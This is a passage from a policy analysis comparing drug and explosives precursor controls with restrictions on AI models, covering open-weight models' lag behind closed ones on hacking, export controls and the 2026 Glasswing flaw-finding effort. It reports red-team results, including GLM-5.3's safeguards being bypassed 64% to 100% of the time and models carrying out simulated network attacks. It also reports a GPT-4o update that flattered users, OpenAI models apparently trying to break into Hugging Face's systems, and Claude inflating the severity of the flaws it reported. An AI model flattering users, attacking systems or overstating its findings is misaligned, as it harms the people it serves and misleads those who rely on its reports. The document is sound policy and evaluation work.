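A permanent control that cut admissions by 5% would need seven and a half years to prevent as many. If admissions recover in a straight line, as assumed here, doubling either the initial fall or the time to full recovery doubles the number of admissions prevented.

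The drug's price in California returned to normal long before hospital admissions did. Unless a price is adjusted for purity, it can look normal while buyers are getting much less of the drug for their money. Anyone who tracked only the price would have concluded after four months that the control had stopped working, when it was still keeping people out of hospital.

### Limiting sales in pharmacies

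Small laboratories got their precursor from cold medicines, which anyone could once buy. Between 2004 and 2006 many US states limited how much a customer could buy, moved the medicines behind the counter, or made buyers show identification and sign a logbook. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) studied these laws in 35 states. According to the Cardiff review, they found that police seized 36% fewer laboratories, but they found no detectable change in arrests, consumption or price.

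Other studies also found that precursor controls reduced seizures of small laboratories. McBride and colleagues estimated that state and federal limits together cut these seizures by 65%. Mississippi's 2005 rules for stores cut them by about 63%, and they fell by at least another half when the state began requiring a prescription in 2010. Yet the price of methamphetamine in Mississippi did not change. In Oregon, seizures did not fall further after the state introduced a prescription rule in 2006, apparently because its earlier limits had left few laboratories to close.

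According to the review, Freylejer and Orr (2023) estimate that the controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Imports from Mexico then rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% in areas near the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest from it. This shift to imports cancelled 62% to 83% of the effect that the controls would otherwise have had on prices.

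The studies disagree about prices. According to the review's figures, Freylejer and Orr found that prices still rose by 30% to 55%. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found no change. The reviewers call the increase minimal, but a rise of that size would normally reduce use somewhat. The safest reading is that pharmacy limits closed many small laboratories and had, at most, a modest effect on how much methamphetamine people took.

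The limits may also have increased other crime. D'Este (2021) found that theft, burglary and serious assault rose by about 3% in states that adopted them. People who had made the drug for themselves may have started stealing to buy it, though the figures cannot establish that.

### Small producers and large ones

These two cases differ partly because of skill and money. People making methamphetamine at home had one practical source, the local pharmacy, and no contacts in the wholesale trade. When pharmacies stopped selling them enough, many gave up production. Large organisations never depended on pharmacies, so the same law left their supply intact and removed some of their competitors.

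The 1995 closures badly hurt even large producers, because many relied on the same few bulk suppliers. Their size helped them find new suppliers, but not quickly enough to prevent a shortage. Small producers were easier to stop permanently, but stopping them had little effect on the market because larger producers could replace the lost supply.

Controls can therefore seriously disrupt professional producers as well as amateurs. How much harm a control prevents depends on how much of the total supply passes through the point it blocks and how well each producer can adapt. Closing a few hundred kitchen laboratories is worthwhile because they endanger people living nearby, but to reduce use of the drug, a government has to interrupt something that the big suppliers cannot replace within a few weeks.

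This comparison is limited because the number of laboratories the police seize depends on how hard they look. The two cases are also about ten years apart, and Mexican producers were a larger presence by the second, so closing American suppliers in 2005 might have achieved much less than it did in 1995. But after the 2007 closure in Mexico, which by then supplied much of the American market, treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and by 48% in Texas. This is some evidence that closing suppliers could still have a large effect in the later period.

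### Explosives precursors

A bomber needs to succeed only once and has no customers to supply. A delay of a few months that would cost a drug producer a great deal of money may matter very little to a patient bomber. But a first-time buyer has no established suppliers and may not know what an ordinary purchase looks like.

The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) judged that restricting materials could not prevent all illegal bombings, and that a more realistic goal was to make bombers' work harder and increase their chance of being caught. British officials had told the report's committee that bombers quickly switched to substitutes once a chemical became hard to get, so the committee concentrated on chemicals that were difficult to replace. It also saw no substantial benefit in controlling precursors alone, because American criminals could easily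 buy or steal commercial explosives.

Twenty years later, the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) returned to the problem of substitution. In Northern Ireland, controls on individual chemicals had given the Provisional IRA an opportunity to change its tactics without doing less damage. The committee therefore recommended controlling several chemicals together. It warned that terrorists could also switch from bombs to knives, guns or vehicles, and it listed as an open question whether such a shift would make the public safer. It compared bans, licences, purchase registers and voluntary measures for shops, and found no clear best option.

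The European Union had by then tried several of these measures. Its 2013 rules, which applied from September 2014, barred the public from buying certain precursors. Member states could instead license buyers or register sales. Sellers also had to report thefts, disappearances and suspicious purchases.

In the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), twelve national authorities, 70% of those that sent in assessments, said that the public's access to the chemicals had clearly fallen under these rules. Few people seem to have missed the chemicals. Fewer than 1,000 people across the EU had applied for a licence, and fewer than 500 had received one. The Commission's earlier *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2017) suggests that hobbyists had switched to less sensitive products. One country that had faced many attempts at misuse reported that its annual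 police cases involving precursors had fallen by a third.

Despite these controls, both the number of terrorist attacks involving explosives precursors and the number of deaths in attacks with explosives rose significantly after 2013. Some attackers had bought restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to be professional users. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) adds that criminals had looked for precursors online and in member states with looser rules, and that registering sales did not deter them. The European Commission's *Executive Summary Sheet* (2018) concludes that the rules had only partly achieved their main aims.

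Differences between countries made the rules easier to evade. Among the countries that issued licences and shared their figures, approval rates ranged from 1% to 86%. A buyer refused in one country might have had little trouble in another, much as waiting periods for guns seem to lose their effect near state borders.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced the 2013 rules. According to EUbusiness, authorities must now screen applicants, including for a criminal record, before issuing a licence. The Commission also set up a programme to monitor the new rules' outputs, results and impact. Outputs such as licences and inspections are easy to count, but counting them cannot show how many attacks the rules prevented.

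### Suspicious purchases as a source of detection

In 2015, German police stopped a planned attack on a cycling race in Frankfurt with the help of a retailer's report about a suspicious purchase. The buyer had reportedly given a false identity, so a rule that relied on names alone might have let him through, but the staff noticed something wrong with the purchase. This is the clearest success in the Commission's evaluation, which mentions several thwarted attacks in which such reports helped but describes only this one.

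Reporting can work even when the buyer gets the chemical, which makes it different from a ban. It also turns adaptation to the defenders' advantage, because someone who has to visit more shops gives more people a chance to notice, as repeated attempts on an AI service do. If each purchase has a probability p of prompting a useful report, the chance of at least one report after n purchases is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

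If each purchase carried a 10% risk (an invented figure), five purchases would carry a 41% risk. This calculation assumes that sellers decide independently, so it overstates the risk if the buyer is good at looking ordinary to all of them.

In practice, the chance of detection varies a great deal between sellers. A market study in one member state found that many retailers did not know they were selling explosives precursors. Online sellers have less opportunity to notice odd behaviour, and in one recent attack the perpetrators had bought reportable chemicals over the internet. One European country of five million people had recorded close to 150 reports since the rules began, but most came from national authorities and the police, and relatively few from shops.

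An increase in reports is also hard to interpret, because sellers may have become more alert or more people may be trying to buy the chemicals. The same problem arose in Queensland, Australia, where pharmacies began recording sales of cold medicines in a shared system in 2005. Once 90% of pharmacies had joined, the police found significantly more drug laboratories. The system may have helped them find laboratories, or there may have been more to find. Researchers pointed to several possible causes, including changes in police practice and a growing number of small laboratories.

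The Commission's best estimate was that reporting cost EU businesses €232 million a year, within a range from €96 million to €368 million. National authorities put the cost of one recent attack at more than €100 million. If that attack was typical, reporting would have to prevent about two a year to pay for itself financially. Both cost estimates are rough, and only 24 of the 273 businesses that researchers surveyed for the evaluation replied.

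### Why rare attacks make the effect hard to measure

Chance alone can hide a large effect when the events are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country suffers four bombings a year on average, and a control prevents one in four. The average falls to three. If bombings occur independently, the difference between the yearly averages over T years before the control and T years after it has a standard error of:

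√((4 + 3) / T)

For the usual 80% chance of detecting the change at the 0.05 level, the difference of one bombing a year must be about 2.8 times the standard error. T must then be about 55, which means 55 years of records before the control and another 55 after it. If the same control cut 4,000 hospital admissions a year by a quarter, about three weeks of records on each side would be enough. Even 55 years may be too few for bombings, because one group may carry out several and they often come in clusters. Deaths are even harder to use, since a single attack can account for most of a year's total.

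The Commission's evaluation drew on less than four years of data, and some countries had only just put the rules into effect. Over the same period, the main threat shifted from separatists to religiously inspired terrorists, and other counter-terrorism measures changed too. Attacks could have risen because the rules failed, or because the threat grew faster than the rules could reduce it.

Governments also tend to tighten controls after an unusually bad year, and the next few years will probably be better whether the new law works or not. This can make a useless control look effective. The EU, for example, called for stricter rules after the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. The evidence from Switzerland has a similar weakness. Bombings there fell significantly around 1980, when the country began requiring buyers of commercial explosives to train for a licence, but the National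 Research Council had only a police scientist's account of this and no comparison with countries that made no change.

Secrecy is a further obstacle, because the Commission could not publish details of the chemicals used in particular attacks and much of the relevant information is classified. When someone abandons a plot because a shop refused to serve them, there is usually no record of it. The National Academies called for research into how difficult a chemical must be to obtain before a terrorist settles for a worse material or a different tactic, but the European evaluations did not measure this.

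## How soon open-weight models match restricted ones

Controls on drug precursors lasted longest when producers had no ready substitute. For someone shut out of a closed AI model, the nearest substitute is usually the best open-weight model, and developers release a better one every few months.

That substitute caps the friction a control can impose, because nobody will take more trouble to get past a control than the substitute would cost them:

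friction = the smaller of (cost of getting past the control, cost of using the substitute)

An attacker who uses an open-weight model as a substitute needs the money and skill to run it, has to accept anything it does worse, and has to wait if it doesn't exist yet. If a criminal would need eight months to fake the work history that a trusted access programme requires, and an equally good open-weight model is five months away, the criminal will wait for the open-weight model. The wait is still five months if the developer tightens its checks until faking a history takes two years. The stricter checks help only against people who cannot use the open-weight model.

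### Calculating the lag

The wait in that example is called the capability lag. Researchers measure it by giving an open-weight model and closed models the same tasks, finding the newest closed model that the open-weight one matches, and counting the time between their releases.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the lag for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to some that call for ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, puts the gap between the two releases at 4.3 months. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only equalled Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months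 before it, on 24 November 2025. AISI therefore put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, shorter than the 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the lag from a later date. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and counts the time since the last day on which no closed model was clearly better. Suppose the first closed models clearly better than GLM-5.2 at hacking were Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April. Epoch would then count from April, so the lag on the day of GLM-5.2's release would be about two months instead of four. The lag would grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model came out. Epoch averages these daily lags.

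AISI's count is more relevant to access controls because it measures how long people waited for an open-weight model that could do what Opus 4.6 did. But it measures the wait only for the newest abilities that GLM-5.2 matched. The wait was longer for any ability that closed models had reached earlier and previous open-weight models had lacked.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed restricted ones by an average of three months since January 2023. The estimate uses an index of general ability that combines results from many benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag since January at four months. The lag is longer on its separate index of hacking ability, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers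 find* reports another estimate for hacking, from Lyptus Research.

| Source | Ability | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
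| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the difference comes from how strictly each source defines a match. Epoch recalculates its index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag would be six months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The same data could support an estimate well above four months.

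The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. By mid-2026 it was roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published, and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and developers of open-weight models seem to do this more. Some of the difference may instead come from how the private tests are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Epoch AI nevertheless lists weaker results on private tests as a reason its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

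Open-weight models also trail by more in hacking than in general ability, at least on Epoch's two indexes. The general index mostly measures mathematics, science and ordinary programming, so it is a poor guide to how long a restriction on hacking will last. It is an even poorer guide for biology, which the hacking estimates don't cover.

The sources also disagree about the trend. AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind restricted ones was shrinking in hacking, while Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capabilities grew by a month. Changing the method of measurement alters the estimates far more than this, so neither trend is good evidence of what the lag will be in 2027. For hacking in 2026, a lag of about four to seven months fits most of the evidence.

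### Kimi K3 and later models

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and was about to publish its weights. CAISI (2026) reports results on two tests. In one, the model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The average score of the top US models on the first test comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

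| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Top US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. CAISI concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alert had no consequences.

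An average score can hide the most important difference between models. K3 scored a little under half as high as the top US models on the browser flaws, but it never gained full control of a target, which is what an attacker wants. Whatever the average lag between open-weight and restricted models, an attacker who needed full control would still have been waiting in July for an open-weight model that could achieve it.

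The comparison also overstates what the public could get from the closed models. The institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary users cannot do that. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone without trusted access might therefore have got more help from K3, even though it is the weaker model.

Open-weight models improved quickly after that. In September, Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks by itself. The post described Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier, as the first model able to do this. Epoch's estimate puts GLM-5.3 somewhat further behind, at 6 to 7 months. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in presenting unguarded rivals as dangerous,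 but also in showing a long lead, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was about four months for people using the service and five for people who wanted their own copy. AISI says the gap has "broadly held" since July, though open-weight models became much more capable between July and December.

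### What makes the lag longer or shorter

The lag tends to be longer for long tasks. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the network attack and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro equalled a five-month-old closed model on short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or lost track of a long plan.

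This difference probably favours skilled attackers. They can take over when a model stalls, so an open-weight model is useful to them once it handles short tasks well. Novices need a model that can do the whole job, and may have to wait months longer for one. A restriction can therefore keep much of its effect on novices after an open-weight release has ended its effect on experts.

Unreleased models make the real gap longer than the measured one. Developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test results. If a company keeps a model internal for three months before releasing it, the model's lead is three months plus the usual lag. Outside defenders benefit from those extra months only if the developer gives them access.

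Distillation of closed models should help open-weight models catch up sooner, but the closed models' safeguards may limit this. Safeguards prevented Zhipu from copying Claude Fable's hacking skills, so access controls can help delay open-weight alternatives to the models they restrict. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. That is plausible, since a copy may miss skills that the original refuses to demonstrate, though Anthropic's research suggests that some dangerous abilities transfer anyway.

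Home computers cannot run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu helped to write, therefore predicts that misuse of the largest models will be concentrated among attackers with money and expertise. But models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

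Someone without the hardware can pay a company to run an open-weight model. At the developers' listed prices, a full-length attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most criminals could afford any of these. Hosting companies can monitor and ban customers, but a banned customer can use the same model through another host. Moonshot's licence requires larger hosting businesses to sign an agreement with the company, which could give Moonshot some influence over hosts that respect the licence.

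### Taking cyberattack material out of the training data

A developer that wants to publish weights can try to make the model less dangerous first. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. It then compared the released model with a version trained without those cuts, as described by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The scores come from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

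| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model was still far better at hacking than K3, which Moonshot had launched 14 weeks earlier. If the score had risen steadily over those weeks, the 9.5 percentage points lost to the cuts would amount to two or three weeks of progress.

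DeepSeek's model further reduces the benefit of Moonshot's cuts. If Moonshot had published the uncut version, attackers could have downloaded a model that scored 90.5%. They could still download DeepSeek's, which scored 85.7%, so the cuts left them about 5 points worse off. The effect on a determined attacker was probably small, though it could grow if DeepSeek and other developers made similar cuts.

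The result may be modest partly because of when Moonshot AI made the cuts. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. If Moonshot made the cuts only in this later training, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks, and developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

Hacking is also hard to filter out of training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and conclude that filtering seems to work best when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering. Several studies have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way. One method needed less than 1% of the computing used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Attack and defence in computer security draw on much of the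 same knowledge, and researchers do not yet know how well filtering can separate them. Filtering may therefore be more useful against biological weapons, where attackers have fewer substitutes and each month of delay may be worth more.

### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer can withdraw a version of a closed model that proves harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned from outside testing that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to make them install a safer version.

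Publishing a model too early may do lasting damage, which is worse than honest users losing some months of access because a developer waited too long. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious when they are unsure how dangerous a model is, though this comparison gives little guidance on how long to wait.

A published model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights, as people learn to use it better, connect it to better tools or pay for more computation. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million, the length of hacking task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. OpenAI can respond with new safeguards because GPT-5.3 Codex is closed, but the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate such improvements before release.

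### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers estimated what a skilled attacker could turn the model into. They trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared the results with existing models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

These versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both fields. gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

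Assessing marginal risk requires a comparison with other open-weight models, and testing the most dangerous version OpenAI could make is more informative than testing the one it released. Epoch's index supports the conclusion on general ability. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, below two Chinese open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version (142.2) and Alibaba's Qwen3 from July (145.8).

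Judging releases by their marginal risk still has a known flaw, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. OpenAI's test also cannot rule out that a better-funded or more inventive group could do more with the weights, or that someone will find a better method years later.

### Whether restricting release backfires

Opponents of restriction argue that it can make AI use harder to supervise. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that when governments or companies restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. By this argument, the authorities then see less of what people do with AI, and the risk may not fall much.

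Gomes supports this with a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. He adds that many countries cannot afford to train their own models, so restrictions would leave them dependent on a few foreign companies.

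This evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but it mostly concerns office workers and chip buyers. It does not show that restricting weights would make attackers harder to monitor. Attackers who use downloaded models already go unmonitored. If nobody has published a model with the ability they need, they would have to steal one, settle for a weaker model or use a monitored service.

The argument is much stronger when only one developer holds back. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, attackers could have used DeepSeek's model, and honest users might have switched to it too. Holding back lengthens the lag only by the time the next developer takes to publish an equally good model, which could be weeks when several companies have similar capabilities. An agreement among the four or five leading developers could lengthen the lag much more, but each would have a commercial reason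 to break it.

Open weights help defenders too, but people disagree about how much. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break into its systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. Both can be right, because a skilled security team can start using a new model much sooner than a hospital can replace its old software.

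The most defensible policy is to restrict models according to how much risk they add beyond what people can already download. Restricting a model that only equals existing downloads burdens honest users considerably and barely hinders attackers. Restriction is easier to justify when a model would let anyone do something new and dangerous, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. It is hard to tell before release which kind a model is, and governments have done little to help so far. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones.

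### Where export controls could still act

Export controls are most powerful while a company still holds the model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Khawam (2026) describes this episode in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and argues that controls can still reduce those risks, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

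A licensing rule of this kind could in principle stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights. It would have little power over Zhipu, Moonshot or DeepSeek, which publish from China and made the open-weight models that led the 2026 hacking tests. Once their weights are online, a rule against sharing them would mostly restrict law-abiding people.

The United States has more influence over the chips that Chinese AI companies need. Chip restrictions make models harder to train, before there is anything to download, and make large models more expensive to run. They have not stopped Chinese developers. DeepSeek built its R1 model under export restrictions, and in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The lag might still have been shorter without the restrictions, but none of the estimates of the lag measures that effect.

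Gomes would go further and build controls into chips, so that a chip could prove what it was running or limit unapproved work. These controls would cover even downloaded copies of a model, which nobody can recall but which still need chips to run. However, chips already in use would lack the controls, and the plan would require agreement between rival governments and protection against surveillance of ordinary users.

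Governments could also try to restrict distillation by controlling who can access closed models' outputs. This would target one of the ways restricted abilities reach open-weight models, and it would not require publishers in China to cooperate. It would be difficult to enforce because the companies involved have quickly replaced banned accounts.

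## What defenders did with the delay in 2026

When an open-weight model will match a restricted one within months, much of the restriction's value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, partly to give them that time. By September anyone could download a model with broadly similar hacking capabilities. The months in between are the closest thing so far to an experiment on the value of delay, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once.

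### From Project Glasswing to Black October

The main events came in this order:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, puts the number of initial partners at about 50.
- April: OpenAI widened its trusted access programme and added GPT-5.4-Cyber. Its Daybreak project also gives defenders early access to its best models, according to Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.
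- Early June: Anthropic expanded Glasswing. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws.
- 14 August: Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, at first only for trusted partners, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports. The weights followed within weeks.
- Early October: Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers of access, according to Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.
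- Late October: so many critical flaws became public at once that people began calling the month "Black October".

GLM-5.3 only roughly matched the best closed models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In simulated tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's. Someone denied access to Mythos Preview in April therefore had a usable substitute by September, a little sooner than the six to seven months that Barry estimates for hacking ability in general.

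### Flaws found, reported and fixed

Outsiders can measure only the part of this work that concerns open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Small teams maintain much of it, often without pay. Anthropic uses its models to search this code for flaws and reports some of them to the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for Mythos Preview and its other models. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the figures for 22 May. Those for 26 August come from Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

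| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | About 23,000 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by outside security firms | Not given | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | About 17% | 12% |

The August column matters most because GLM-5.3's weights came out at about that time. In August, roughly five in six of the flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no patch, and nine in ten of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer. About half of the reports that maintainers had received by November arrived after 26 August, so the people handling them learned of the flaws after the preparation window had closed.

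Maintainers patched about 3.4 flaws a day between May and August, and about 3.1 a day between August and November. Over the second period, Anthropic's models produced about 174 new candidate flaws a day. Doubling the number of reports had no visible effect on the number of repairs. At the November rate, patching everything already reported would take four years. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are duplicates and others describe bugs that maintainers have good reason to leave unfixed.

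*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) and other trade-press coverage give a much lower figure of 217 fixes, which comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the difference. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger figure is the better measure of repair, but the gap still reflects badly on Anthropic's record-keeping. Garrity had pointed out a similar gap in September, when the two counts were 202 and 421.

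Neither count includes what the Glasswing partners did with their own software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find a flaw in a product and fix it without telling anyone how they found it. Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). An internal "issue" may be as minor as a wrong setting, so the 18,000 figure is not comparable with the 629. Even so, the delay was probably far more useful to organisations that owned the software, had the model and employed people to act on the results.

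### Why repair was slower than discovery

A model can produce a possible flaw in minutes, but several people then have to deal with it. Anthropic sends many of its findings to six outside security firms, which reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those as real. Only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers through this route, partly because some were duplicates. Anthropic says that it and the firms also lack the capacity to report many flaws they have already confirmed.

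The maintainers were short of time too. They were already receiving a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people, and some asked Anthropic to send its own more slowly so that they could design patches, according to a news report reposted on longform.social. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. By November they had responded to 71% of the reports, which suggests that the delay came mostly from the time needed to fix the flaws rather than from ignoring the reports.

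Some of that work turned out to be unnecessary. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five "confirmed" Mythos findings and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later published reports to curl, the project rejected 19 as not security flaws, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers who can't trust the ratings have to read every report before deciding what to fix first.

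Curl's experience is hard to reconcile with a 94% confirmation rate, though curl is only one project. The two figures measure different things, which partly explains the gap. The outside firms count a bug as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer considers it harmless. The 94% rate also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms had reviewed, so it may not hold for the rest.

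In October Anthropic tried to get around the shortage of reviewers with OSS Scanner, which sends bug reports to open-source projects that ask for them, without a person checking the reports first (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers who wanted reports in bulk had received nearly 5,000 by the launch. Maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves. Later that month curl stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity and told people to file them publicly, because it was receiving too many from all sources.

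Cornelißen runs a small AI flaw-finding service that takes the opposite approach, checking every finding and attaching evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an interest in the comparison, and an average of eight reports per project is relatively easy to handle. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence. If maintainers' time is the main limit on repairs, a hundred reliable reports may lead to more patches than a thousand doubtful ones.

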